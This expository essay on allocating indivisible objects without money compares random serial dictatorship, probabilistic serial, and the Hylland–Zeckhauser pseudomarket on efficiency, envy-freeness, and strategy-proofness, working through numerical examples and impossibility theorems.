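# Pseudomarkets and Approximate Competitive Equilibrium for Assignment without Money: Efficiency, Fairness, and the Costs of Reporting and Computing

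## Sharing indivisible things by lottery, and what makes a method good

The assignment problem is how to give each of n people exactly one of n objects when nobody pays. Universities face it when they assign dormitory rooms, employers when they assign parking spaces, and legislatures when they assign committee seats. The objects are indivisible, several people may want the same one, and the institution does not know who wants what until it asks. One solution is a pseudomarket, in which the institution gives everyone the same budget of token money, worthless outside the mechanism, looks for prices at which demand meets supply, and gives people what they would buy at those prices. The company Cognomos runs a market of this kind for university courses, as Vazirani and Yannakakis note in *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Mechanism for One-Sided Matching Markets*.

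Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, introduced both the problem and the first pseudomarket for it. They conceded that some people would happily let well-to-do students buy the best dormitories, but they took society's decision against selling as given and asked how well places could be allocated without it.

Indivisible things are hard to allocate fairly without money. If two people want the same room and care about nothing else, whoever goes without it will envy the other. Even cash compensation fails with such people, as Velez (2016) points out in *Fairness and externalities*. They can still share the room over time or share the chance of getting it. The arithmetic is the same for half the year in room A as for a 50% chance of room A, and most of the theory is about chances.

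A random assignment is a table with a row for each person and a column for each object. Each entry is the probability that the person receives the object. Every row and column sums to one, because each person receives exactly one object and each object goes to exactly one person.

### From a table to a draw

Take three people and three rooms:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
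| Person 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A single draw has to assign all the rooms together, because if each person tossed their own coin, persons 1 and 2 would both win room A a quarter of the time. It is not obvious that a joint draw with the right odds exists for every table.

The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1946 and John von Neumann proved again in 1953, states that every such table is a weighted average of definite assignments. The table above is an equal mix of two assignments, A-C-B (person 1 gets A, person 2 gets C, person 3 gets B) and B-A-C. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives each person the odds in their row. In general, the number of assignments needed grows no faster than n², and a computer can find them quickly, as Tröbst and Vazirani (2025) state in *Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets*.

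Hylland and Zeckhauser gave a procedure that carries out the draw without first listing the assignments. It starts at any entry strictly between zero and one, moves along the row to another such entry, then along that column to another, and keeps alternating until the path closes into a loop. In the table above, the loop runs through person 1's A and B, person 3's B and C, and person 2's C and A. The procedure marks the loop's entries alternately plus and minus, then randomly either raises the pluses and lowers the minuses or does the reverse, by the largest amount that pushes no entry below zero. Row and column sums stay the same because every row or column on the loop has one plus and one minus, and the odds are set so that no entry changes on average. At least one entry drops to zero each time, so the process eventually ends, in this example after one draw.

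A designer can therefore work out the table of probabilities first and hold the draw later. Unlike rooms, probabilities can be divided as finely as the designer likes.

### What people report, and how to judge the result

An ordinal report ranks the items, for example A first, then B, then C. A cardinal report attaches numbers to them, say 100 for A, 42 for B and 0 for C. These numbers describe attitudes to gambles, so this person finds B exactly as good as a 42% chance of A with C otherwise. The value of a lottery is its expected utility, which is the sum of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of A or C is therefore worth 50 to this person, who prefers it to B for certain. Only the relative gaps between the numbers matter, so multiplying all three by ten or adding seven to each leaves the person's preferences over lotteries unchanged.

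*Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (2026) observes that most mechanisms used in practice collect only rankings. Vazirani and Yannakakis give an example of the information this loses. One student rates four courses 100, 95, 2 and 0, another rates them 100, 5, 2 and 0, and the first course has one free seat. The ratings show that the seat should go to the second student, because the first likes the second course almost as much. But both students rank the courses in the same order, so a method that uses only rankings has to toss a coin.

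A method that ignores how strongly people prefer one object to another can be efficient in one sense but not in another. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This test can be applied ex post, to the final assignment after the draw, or ex ante, to the lotteries people hold before it. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's example, three people all rank A over B over C. Two of them value the objects at 100, 10 and 0, and the third values them at 100, 80 and 0. If they choose in random order, each gets each object with probability one third, and their expected utilities are 36⅔, 36⅔ and 60. Every final assignment is efficient ex post, because any change hurts somebody. But the lottery is not efficient ex ante, because their expected utilities would rise to 50, 50 and 80 if the third person took B and the other two tossed a coin for A,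 with the loser getting C.

Ex ante efficiency is therefore the stricter test, and it implies ex post efficiency. Suppose the lottery could produce an assignment that could be changed to make someone better off and no one worse off. The designer could shift that assignment's probability to the improved one, making the table of probabilities better for someone and worse for no one, so the original table was not ex ante efficient.

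An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. The coin-toss arrangement is envy-free ex ante, meaning before the coin is tossed, because the third person values B at 80 and the others' gamble at 50, while the first two value their gamble at 50 and B at 10. After the toss, the loser envies the winner, and no method can rule that out when the objects are indivisible.

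The last criterion is strategy-proofness, which means that no one can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. The method Harvard College used in 1977 to assign freshmen to residential houses was far from strategy-proof. It put the students in random order and filled as many first choices as it could, then went back for second choices, then third. A student whose favourite house was popular could gain by listing a less popular second choice first, giving up a small chance of the favourite for a much better chance of the second choice. Hylland and Zeckhauser report that administrators believed many students did this.

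### Two methods that ask only for a ranking

Random serial dictatorship, also called random priority, is the simplest repair. It puts people in a random order, with every order equally likely. The first person takes their favourite object, the second takes their favourite of the rest, and so on. A person's ranking doesn't affect which objects remain when their turn comes, and they receive the remaining object they ranked highest. A false ranking therefore cannot help them and may hurt them, which makes the method strategy-proof. Its final assignments are also efficient ex post. Colleges use it widely for dormitory rooms, and organisers of shows and games use it for scarce tickets.

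Random serial dictatorship is not envy-free, even though everybody has the same chance of every place in the order and picks the best thing available. *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* (Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers had claimed in conversation that it was, as did the method's Wikipedia article until recently. An example with three people shows the claim is false. Person 1 ranks A, B, C and likes A and B almost equally; person 2 ranks B, A, C; person 3 ranks A, C, B. Over the six possible orders, person 1 gets A three times, B once and C twice. Person 2 gets B five times, losing it only when person 3 goes first and person 1 second. If A and B are worth about 1 to person 1 and C is worth nothing, person 1 would prefer person 2's lottery, worth about 5/6, to their own, worth about 4/6.

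Copying person 2's ranking would not necessarily give person 1 the lottery that person 2 holds, because person 2 would still be competing for B.

A simple proof shows that person 1 values person 2's chances at no more than twice their own. The proof pairs each order in which person 1 chooses before person 2 with the order that swaps them. In the first order, person 1 gets an object they value at least as much as the one person 2 gets. They also value it at least as much as the object person 2 gets in the swapped order, because person 2 then chooses from the same objects person 1 had. So twice the total value person 1 gets in the orders where they choose first is at least the total value they place on person 2's objects across all orders. Connor and colleagues lowered the bound to √2, about 1.41, and earlier examples had already shown that it can't be any lower. That seems a tolerable flaw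 for such a simple method, though it is a worst case and we can infer little from it about typical dormitories.

The waste in random priority is easier to see. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms* (Che and Kojima, 2010) gives an example in which four people compete for two objects, so two get nothing. Two people prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. Each gets their favourite with probability 5/12, the other object with probability 1/12, and nothing with probability 1/2. A person gets the other object when they come second in the order, after someone with the same taste. If people with opposite tastes traded these 1/12 chances, each would have a 1/2 chance of their favourite, which everyone would prefer whatever their utilities.

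*A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) defines a criterion, ordinal efficiency, that rules out this kind of waste. A table is ordinally efficient if no other table gives every person at least as good a chance of getting their first choice, one of their top two, one of their top three and so on, and gives someone a strictly better chance of at least one of these. Ordinal efficiency is weaker than ex ante efficiency and stronger than ex post efficiency.

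Their method, probabilistic serial, achieves it. The method treats each object as a cake made of probability. Everyone starts eating their favourite cake at the same time and eats at the same speed. When a cake runs out, those eating it move to their favourite of the cakes that remain. After one unit of time, each person has eaten one unit in total, and the amount they ate of each cake is their probability of getting that object. With Che and Kojima's four people, two eat A and two eat B, so both cakes run out at time 1/2 and nobody eats any of their second choice.

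With the three people from the envy example, persons 1 and 3 finish A at time 1/2. Person 1 then joins person 2 in eating the rest of B, while person 3 starts on C. B runs out at time 3/4, and all three then finish C together.

| Chances of A, B, C | Random serial dictatorship | Probabilistic serial |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (A, B, C) | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Person 2 (B, A, C) | 0, 5/6, 1/6 | 0, 3/4, 1/4 |
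| Person 3 (A, C, B) | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |

Person 1 no longer envies anyone. This method always prevents envy, because everyone eats at the same speed and each person eats their favorite of whatever is left at each moment.

But a person can now gain by lying. Suppose person 2 claims to like A best. Three people share A and finish it at time 1/3, persons 1 and 2 then split B evenly, and person 2 ends up with 1/3 of A and 1/2 of B instead of 3/4 of B. Person 2 is better off if A is worth more than three quarters as much to them as B, and C is worth nothing. The lie works because person 2 gets a share of A before it runs out and can still get half of B afterward. Garg, Tao and Végh (2025), in *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms*, cite a 2024 proof by Wang, Wei and Zhang that a misreport never multiplies a person's expected utility by more than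 1.5.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with four or more people and objects, no method based on rankings is ordinally efficient and strategy-proof while also treating people who report the same ranking equally. Both methods are also limited because rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one object to another. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's example of three people with identical rankings, each method gives everybody a one-third chance of each object and misses the arrangement that all three prefer.

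### Equal incomes

Older work on divisible goods suggests how to use the missing information. Duncan Foley proposed the envy test in 1967, under which an allocation is equitable if nobody would want to change places with anyone else. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, called an allocation fair if it is both envy-free and efficient. A market achieves both if everyone starts with the same wealth.

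Suppose people split all the goods equally and then trade at market prices. Everyone starts with the same goods, so everyone has the same budget at any prices. No one prefers another person's purchases to their own, because they could have bought those instead. The outcome is also efficient if people always want more of something. Anything a person likes better than their own purchases costs more than their budget, so an alternative that was better for some and worse for none would cost more than all the goods are worth, which is impossible.

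Without equal budgets, trade can leave one person envying another. Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia (2025), in *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory*, give an example with two people and one unit each of two goods. Person 1 always spends half their income on each good, and person 2 spends two thirds of theirs on the first. If person 1 starts with all of the first good and person 2 with all of the second, trade leaves person 1 with (1/2, 2/3) and person 2 with (1/2, 1/3). Person 2 has as much of the first good as person 1 but less of the second, and so envies person 1. If each starts with half of each good, their budgets are equal, and trade leaves person 1 with (3/7, 3/5) and person 2 with (4/7, 2/5), so neither envies the other.

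Hervés-Beloso and colleagues question the envy test for societies where people start with unequal property or have contributed unequal effort. This objection is weaker for a university's rooms or course seats, which no student owns at the start, although it can still apply when some students have seniority or already occupy a room.

Indivisibility is the bigger obstacle. If two people, each with a budget of 1, want the same house, no price clears the market, because both would buy it at any price up to 1 and neither could at a higher price. Hylland and Zeckhauser got around this by selling probability shares of the houses instead of the houses themselves. Eric Budish later adapted equal incomes to whole bundles, such as a term's courses, by letting incomes differ slightly and the market clear only approximately.

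An equal-income market requires more information and more computation than a ranking method does. Participants must say in numbers how much they like each option, which few people have ever had reason to do, and Hylland and Zeckhauser expected that some would lump together everything below their top three. Random serial dictatorship needs only a shuffled list of participants, and probabilistic serial needs little more than a record of when each object runs out. An equal-income market needs prices that balance the demand for every object at once, when a change in any one price can shift demand for all the others. Katta and Sethuraman (2004), in *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain*, counted both requirements as drawbacks. The market needs people's full utility functions, and someone must then solve a fixed-point problem, that is, find prices that the resulting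 demand gives no reason to change.

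## The Hylland–Zeckhauser pseudomarket: how it works and what is proved about it

In the Hylland–Zeckhauser pseudomarket, each person reports a number for every object instead of trading, and a computer works out from those numbers what the person would buy. Hylland and Zeckhauser considered having an announcer call out prices and adjust them while people shopped for probabilities, but many rounds of shopping would take people far longer than filling in one report. A market in lotteries can run on such reports as long as people judge a lottery by its expected utility, because n numbers then determine how a person compares any two lotteries over n objects. In an ordinary market, a report would have to describe what the person would want at every possible price, which is too unwieldy to write down.

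### Reports, budgets and prices

Everyone gets a budget of 1 token. Object j has a price pⱼ for the whole object, so a 0.4 chance of it costs 0.4pⱼ. Write uᵢⱼ for the value that person i reports for object j, and xᵢⱼ for the probability of j that person i buys. At given prices, the computer solves the following problem for each person:

maximise Σⱼ uᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1, Σⱼ pⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ 1, and xᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

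The first constraint ensures that the person gets exactly one object, and the second keeps them within budget. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

If the budget were the only constraint, a person would spend it all on the object with the most utility per token. Because the probabilities must also total one, people often mix an object that costs more than 1 with one that costs less, and there is always a best choice that uses at most two objects. Vazirani and Yannakakis give an example in which a person values two objects at 10 and 2 and their prices are 2 and 0.1. The best purchase is a 9/19 chance of the first and a 10/19 chance of the second, which uses the whole budget.

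If the price of the second object doubles to 0.2, this person buys more of it, 5/9 instead of 10/19, because they can now afford less of the expensive object and have to fill the gap with the cheap one. Hylland and Zeckhauser warned that such cases would arise, and that raising the price of an over-demanded object could therefore increase demand for it. Simple trial and error worked in every example they tried, but to guarantee a result they also adapted an algorithm by the economist Herbert Scarf. It clears the market while giving each person a lottery as close as desired to their best affordable one.

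Prices clear the market when, for each object, the probabilities people buy add up to one, or to the number of places if the object has several. The purchases then form a random assignment, and the institution holds a lottery with those probabilities to decide who gets what.

Hylland and Zeckhauser worked through an example with 21 people and three positions, A, B and C, with seven places each. A costs 10/7 tokens, B costs 8/7 and C is free, so one token buys a 7/10 chance of A or a 7/8 chance of B. Ten people buy the chance of A and eight buy the chance of B, and they get C if they miss out. The three who like C best take it for certain and leave their tokens unspent. One of the eight who buy B prefers A, rating A at 100, B at 86 and C at 0, but chooses B because a 7/8 chance of it is worth 75.25, while a 7/10 chance of A is worth only 70.

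Formally, an HZ equilibrium is a list of non-negative prices p and a random assignment x that meet four conditions:

1. The probabilities of each object total one: Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every j.
2. Each person's probabilities total one and cost at most 1.
3. No lottery the person can afford has a higher expected utility.
4. Among the affordable lotteries with that expected utility, none costs less.

The fourth condition looks like a technicality, but without it the outcome can be inefficient.

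### One market, two equilibria

Suppose persons 1 and 2 value A, B and C at 1, 0.2 and 0, and person 3 values them at 1, 0.8 and 0. All three rank the objects the same way, so random serial dictatorship gives everyone a one-third chance of each object. The pseudomarket has two equilibria in which C is free.

| | Random serial dictatorship | Prices 2, 1, 0 | Prices 2.5, 0.5, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2: chances of A, B, C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 3/8, 1/8, 1/2 |
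| Person 3: chances of A, B, C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/4, 3/4, 0 |
| Utility of persons 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Utility of person 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

At prices of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, a token buys half of A or all of B. Half of A is worth 0.5 to everyone. All of B is worth 0.2 to persons 1 and 2, so they each buy half of A and take half of C. It is worth 0.8 to person 3, who buys it. The purchases of each object add up to one.

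At prices 2.5, 0.5 and 0, both A and B give persons 1 and 2 a utility of 0.4 per token, so they are indifferent between all ways of spending their whole token on A and B that keep the two probabilities' sum at or below one. One such way is to buy 3/8 of A for 0.9375 tokens and 1/8 of B for 0.0625. Person 3 can buy all of B for half a token and use the other half to exchange a quarter of it for A, at 2 tokens per unit, which leaves 1/4 of A and 3/4 of B. Again each object's probabilities add up to one.

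Persons 1 and 2 would be just as happy with 0.4 of A and 0.6 of C, but if both bought that, people would hold 1.05 units of A in total, so the computer has to choose their lotteries carefully. Hylland and Zeckhauser noted that the only clearing prices may leave someone indifferent between lotteries, and that picking the right one then takes information about everyone else's preferences, which is another reason to let a computer do the buying.

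The two equilibria lead to different draws. In the first, person 3 gets B and the other two toss a coin for A. In the second, this happens with probability 3/4, and with probability 1/4 person 3 gets A and the other two toss a coin for B.

So who benefits from having a market depends on which equilibrium is chosen. Compared with random serial dictatorship, persons 1 and 2 each gain 0.1 in the first equilibrium and nothing in the second, while person 3 gains 0.2 and 0.25 respectively. Averaging the prices doesn't give a compromise equilibrium, because at prices of 2.25, 0.75 and 0, people would ask for about 1.06 units of A and only 0.83 of B.

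Hylland and Zeckhauser knew that a market could have several equilibria and that people could disagree about which was best. They pointed out that someone might misreport to steer the computer towards a different equilibrium, and suggested making the computer's choice partly random. They did not say which equilibrium an institution should prefer, and the definition above provides no basis for choosing one.

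### Why one price can always be zero

Many price lists can support the same assignment. If the prices pⱼ support an assignment in equilibrium, so do the prices 1 + r(pⱼ − 1) for any positive number r. Because the probabilities in a lottery total one, a lottery that cost c now costs 1 + r(c − 1). This new cost is at most 1 exactly when c was, and the ranking of lotteries by cost is unchanged, so everyone makes the same choice as before. With r = 1/2, for example, the prices 2, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and an even chance of A or C still costs exactly 1.

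Vazirani and Yannakakis remove this freedom by setting the lowest price to zero, as Hylland and Zeckhauser did. If the lowest price m is below 1, choosing r = 1/(1 − m) brings it to zero. The lowest price cannot be above 1, because then nobody could afford any lottery. If it equals 1, every price must equal 1, since n people have only n tokens to pay for n objects. Everyone can then afford their favourite, so all prices can be set to zero without changing what anyone can afford.

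The two equilibria in the example are not rescaled versions of each other, because rescaling leaves a price of 1 unchanged whatever r is, and B costs 1 in the first equilibrium but 0.5 in the second.

A free object also lets everyone buy a complete lottery, because anyone who runs out of tokens before their probabilities sum to one can make up the rest with that object.

### Why clearing prices exist

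Hylland and Zeckhauser used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every such market has an equilibrium. The theorem applies to a rule that assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set. The rule must also satisfy a continuity condition: if a sequence of points converges to x, and a sequence of members of their assigned subsets converges to y, then y belongs to the subset assigned to x. Any such rule has a fixed point, which is a point that belongs to its own assigned subset.

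Their article only outlines the proof. A fuller sketch can combine the analysis of demand in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) with a pricing rule from *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2021).

Let a point consist of a provisional price list q, with every price between 0 and n, and one lottery for each person. The rule assigns new lotteries and new prices to each point.

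- For the lotteries, subtract the lowest price in q from every price, so that at least one object is free. Then take, for each person, all the cheapest of their best affordable lotteries at these prices.
- For the prices, look at the lotteries in the point and add up the demand for each object. An object with total demand above one gets the price n, and an object with total demand below one gets the price 0. If demand is exactly one, any price from 0 to n will do.

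These sets are convex. A mixture of two cheapest best lotteries is also a cheapest best lottery, because its utility and cost are weighted averages of theirs.

The free object prevents jumps in what people can afford. If prices rise slightly, a person who was spending their whole budget can move a little probability to the free object and still afford nearly the same lottery. Without a free object, a rise in every price from 1 to 1.01 could take a person with a budget of 1 from affording every lottery to affording none.

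Kakutani's theorem gives a point that the rule maps to itself, where people hold their best lotteries at the adjusted prices and the provisional prices fit the demand. Each of the n people buys a total probability of one, so total demand equals total supply. If the market did not clear at this point, some object would therefore have demand below one and another would have demand above one. The first object would have a provisional price of 0, so subtracting the lowest price would change nothing, and the second object would cost n. People would then be spending more than n tokens on the second object, which is impossible because they have only n tokens between them, so the market must clear.

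The argument proves that an equilibrium exists but does not show how to find one. Vazirani and Yannakakis give a four-person example whose only equilibrium involves irrational numbers.

Giving people tokens rather than equal shares of the objects also matters, although the two are equivalent in the markets for divisible goods described earlier. Hylland and Zeckhauser give an example with one place in A and two in B. Persons 1 and 2 prefer A, and person 3 prefers B. With tokens, A costs 2 and B is free, persons 1 and 2 buy half of A each, and person 3 takes B. If everyone instead starts with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B, no prices clear the market. When A costs more than B, persons 1 and 2 can afford only the third of A they started with, so nobody buys the third that person 3 wants to sell. Lowering the price of A towards that of B doesn't let them buy more, because it also lowers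 the value of what they own. When A costs no more than B, persons 1 and 2 each want all of A.

### Envy-freeness and efficiency

An HZ equilibrium is envy-free for the same reason as an equal-budget market in divisible goods: each person could have bought anyone else's lottery.

This also guarantees everyone a minimum utility. Someone who likes their own lottery at least as much as everyone else's must like it at least as much as the average of the n lotteries, which is a 1/n chance of each object. In the example, the minimum is 0.4 for persons 1 and 2 and 0.6 for person 3. Random serial dictatorship would give them these same utilities, because they all have the same ranking. In the second equilibrium, persons 1 and 2 get exactly the minimum.

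Equal budgets do not produce equally good outcomes. Someone who likes an unpopular position may get it for certain while nobody else has more than a 60% chance of their first choice. Hylland and Zeckhauser saw nothing unfair in this, which seems right, since guaranteeing that person the position takes nothing from people who don't want it.

The earlier efficiency argument, with one extra step, also proves ex ante efficiency here. As before, an assignment that made some people better off and nobody worse off would give the people it made better off lotteries that cost more than their current ones. The extra step is to show that everyone else's new lotteries must cost at least as much as their current ones, which holds because the fourth condition rules out a cheaper lottery that is at least as good. The new assignment would then cost more in total than the current one, which is impossible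 because both hand out exactly one unit of every object.

The proof fails if people may pick any of their best lotteries. Miralles and Pycia (2021), in *Foundations of pseudomarkets*, give an example with one unit of X and two of Y. Person 1 prefers X, person 2 prefers Y, and person 3 is indifferent. X costs 2 and Y is free. Persons 1 and 3 each buy half of X and half of Y, and person 2 takes Y. The market clears and everyone has a best affordable lottery, but person 3 gains nothing from having half of X, so giving all of X to person 1 would help person 1 and hurt nobody. Under the cheapest-lottery rule, person 3 would take Y, and the price of X could fall to 1, where person 1 can afford all of it.

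The rule matters only for people who are indifferent between two or more favourite objects. Anyone who cannot afford their highest possible utility spends their whole budget, because they could use any leftover tokens to improve their lottery. All their best lotteries therefore cost exactly 1. Someone with a single favourite who can afford it has only one best lottery. Ties for favourite are probably common in practice, though, for instance when a student finds several rooms equally good.

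Becker and colleagues examined which of these results hold when people violate expected utility theory, as experiments show they often do. They allowed any continuous and convex preferences over lotteries, even cyclic ones. Equilibria still exist and are still envy-free, and no other assignment makes everyone strictly better off, but full efficiency can fail. In one of their examples, two people rank a over b over c, and the third prefers b to a and a to c but is indifferent between b and c. For a particular set of such preferences over lotteries, they proved that no assignment is both efficient and envy-free. For a broad class of preferences that includes expected utility, an efficient and envy-free equilibrium does exist if each person's preferences among the objects are transitive, which the third person's are not. Transitivity is a mild requirement, so the efficiency result does not depend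 heavily on expected utility. The simple reports do depend on it, because n numbers are otherwise not enough to describe a person's preferences.

### Can prices support every efficient assignment?

The efficiency proof doesn't rely on equal budgets, so it also applies when some people have more tokens than others. Miralles and Pycia proved the converse. When each person receives one object and judges lotteries by expected utility, any ex ante efficient assignment is an equilibrium for some prices and some budgets, which may be unequal.

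In the earlier example, suppose the institution tosses a fair coin to choose between the two equilibria. Before the toss, persons 1 and 2 each have a 7/16 chance of A, a 1/16 chance of B and a 1/2 chance of C, and person 3 has a 1/8 chance of A and a 7/8 chance of B. Their expected utilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.825. Persons 1 and 2 have some chance of getting each object, which is a best choice for them only if B costs a fifth as much as A when C is free. At prices of 2.5, 0.5 and 0, their lotteries cost 1.125 each and person 3's costs 0.75. The assignment is an equilibrium with those budgets, so it is efficient. It is also envy-free because it averages two envy-free assignments. An assignment can therefore be efficient and envy-free without equal budgets, although equal budgets guarantee freedom from envy.

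The proof of the corresponding classic theorem for ordinary markets fails here. That proof compares two sets of total quantities: those available, and those that would be enough to make someone better off and nobody worse off. A flat surface separates the two sets, and its slope gives the prices. The surface may touch the second set, which is harmless when people always want more of something but can be a problem in an assignment market, where people can have all they want and some prices are zero.

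Miralles and Pycia illustrate this with three copies of X and one each of Y and Z. Two people value X, Y and Z at 1/2, 0 and 1, and two others value them at 0, 1 and 1/2. It is efficient to give each of the first pair an even chance of X or Z, and each of the second pair an even chance of X or Y. The standard argument allows prices at which only Z costs anything, but the second pair would then take Y, which is free and which they prefer to their lottery. If instead X is free, Y and Z cost 2 each and everyone has a budget of 1, people buy exactly this assignment. Miralles and Pycia showed that such prices always exist. With finitely many objects and expected utility, both sets have flat faces, so one can tilt the surface until it no longer touches any improvement.

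The theorem needs a stronger condition when people receive bundles of objects and the price of a bundle is the sum of the prices of its parts. Suppose two people share objects 1, 2, 3 and 4 and take two each. Person 1 values the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} at 1, and person 2 values {1, 4} and {2, 3} at 1. Both value {1, 3} and {2, 4} at 0.9 and the other pairs at 0. If one person gets a favourite pair, the other is left with a worthless one, so assigning {1, 3} and {2, 4} by coin toss is efficient. But no prices support this lottery, because an even chance of {1, 3} or {2, 4} costs half the sum of the four prices, and so does an even chance of {1, 2} or {3, 4}, which person 1 prefers.

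The two favourite lotteries use the right quantity of each object on average, but no joint draw can deliver both, because the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem does not extend to bundles. Miralles and Pycia therefore require that no assignment improve on the chosen one, even an assignment that is feasible only on average. An assignment that meets this stricter condition is an equilibrium for some prices and budgets. For courses, such assignments exist whenever students have strict preferences over bundles. Letting students choose whole schedules one after another produces one, but the result is not fair.

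Miralles and Pycia conclude that designers who want efficiency can restrict their attention to pseudomarkets, at least in large markets, where misreporting gains people little. But an institution can't use the theorem to set budgets without already knowing what people want, because each person's budget is the cost of the lottery they are meant to receive. Hylland and Zeckhauser had noticed a similar limit. Every outcome of their market maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities, but the right weights depend on those utilities. If an institution fixed the weights in advance and announced them, people would have strong incentives to misreport.

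## Truthful reporting and the loss from asking only for rankings

The Hylland–Zeckhauser market uses the values people report, and the three-person example shows how someone can gain by reporting false ones. Persons 1 and 2 value A, B and C at 1, 0.2 and 0, and person 3 values them at 1, 0.8 and 0. Suppose the computer picks the equilibrium with prices 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C when everyone is truthful. Person 3 then gets B for certain, which is worth 0.8 to them.

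If person 3 reports a value of 0.4 for B, those prices no longer clear the market. A token buys all of B or half of A, and by the false report half of A is worth more, so all three people would buy half of A and nobody would buy B. B must therefore become cheaper relative to A. Persons 1 and 2 won't buy any B until it costs only a fifth as much as A, and before that point person 3 won't buy all of it, because they would rather spend part of their token on A. The three people spend three tokens in total, so the prices of A and B must add up to 3, and the only equilibrium prices are 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Person 3 gets a quarter of A and three quarters of B, which is worth 0.85 at their true values, while the utility of persons 1 and 2 falls from 0.5 to 0.4 each.

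Picking the other equilibrium under truthful reports only changes who gains from lying. At prices 2.5, 0.5 and 0, person 1 has a utility of 0.4 but can gain by reporting a value of 0.5 for B. Persons 1 and 3 would then each want three quarters of B at those prices, so the prices must change, and the only remaining equilibrium has prices 2, 1 and 0. Person 1 then gets half of A, worth 0.5. Choosing between the equilibria at random, as Hylland and Zeckhauser suggested, doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because each lie leaves only the equilibrium that the liar prefers.

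### Zhou's theorem

David Gale conjectured in 1987 that no method could stop people from gaining by misreporting their preferences without giving up efficiency or fairness. Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, proved a stronger version: with three or more people and as many objects, no method is strategy-proof, ex ante efficient and symmetric. Symmetry means that people with the same utilities get the same expected utility, which is a weaker condition than envy-freeness.

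Any two of the three properties are compatible. Random serial dictatorship is strategy-proof and symmetric, and the Hylland–Zeckhauser market is efficient and symmetric. Letting people choose in a fixed order is strategy-proof, and also efficient if nobody is indifferent between objects, but it favours whoever comes first.

*Note on Gale's conjecture in one-sided matching problems* (Anno, 2024) gives a short proof of a slightly more general result. For three people, the proof begins by assuming that a method has all three properties.

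1. Start with three people who each want A and value B and C at zero. By symmetry, each has a 1/3 chance of A.
2. Let person 3 also value C a little. Nobody else values C, so efficiency requires that person 3 gets C whenever they miss A. Their chance of A must stay at 1/3. If it rose, a person who wanted only A would pretend to like C. If it fell, a person who liked C very slightly would pretend not to.
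3. Let person 2 also value B a little. By the same reasoning everyone keeps a 1/3 chance of A. Person 2 gets B with probability 2/3, person 3 gets C with probability 2/3, and person 1 gets the remaining third of each.
4. Let person 1 value B as well, though less than person 2 does. Neither can now have more than a 1/3 chance of A, or someone who wanted only A would copy their report. Person 1 must also do at least as well as by claiming to want only A, which would bring a 1/3 chance of each object. Efficiency favours person 2 in the contest for B, since any C in person 2's lottery would leave room for a trade that helped person 2 and hurt nobody. Only one outcome fits all this: person 2 gets 1/3 of A and 2/3 of B, and person 1 gets 1/3 of each object.
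5. If person 1 claimed to value B more than person 2 does, their places would be reversed. Person 1 would get 2/3 of B instead of 1/3 and no less of A, so person 1 gains by lying, and the method is not strategy-proof after all.

The contest for B becomes an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays nothing, so everyone has a reason to bid too high.

Anno's version replaces symmetry with a weaker condition. It implies that any strategy-proof and ex ante efficient method will, in some cases, leave someone with less utility than they would get from an equal chance of every object. The Hylland–Zeckhauser market guarantees everyone at least that much utility.

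Bogomolnaia and Moulin found a similar conflict when reports are restricted to rankings. Mennle and Seuken (2020), in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem*, identified more precisely which requirements cause it. If a person swaps two neighbouring objects in their ranking, a strategy-proof method cannot change their chances of the objects ranked above the pair or below it. Mennle and Seuken proved that these two requirements alone rule out a method that is both symmetric and ordinally efficient. Probabilistic serial violates the requirement about lower-ranked objects. In the earlier example, when person 2 swapped A and B, their chance of C fell from 1/4 to 1/6, although they ranked C last both times.

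### Large markets

Hylland and Zeckhauser conjectured that people would no longer gain by lying in a large market. If one person's report has no effect on prices, a false report can only get them a lottery they could have bought already. Since the market is envy-free, they like their own lottery at least as much as that one.

Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, generalized this argument. They assume a fixed, finite list of possible utility functions, and that each participant treats the other people's reports as independent draws from a distribution that gives every function on the list a positive probability. A method is strategy-proof in the large if, for every such distribution, the expected gain from misreporting goes to zero as the number of people n grows. They proved that every envy-free method that treats people alike has this property. For any ε > 0,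 the expected gain is at most a constant times n^(−1/2+ε), so it shrinks at least roughly as fast as 1/√n.

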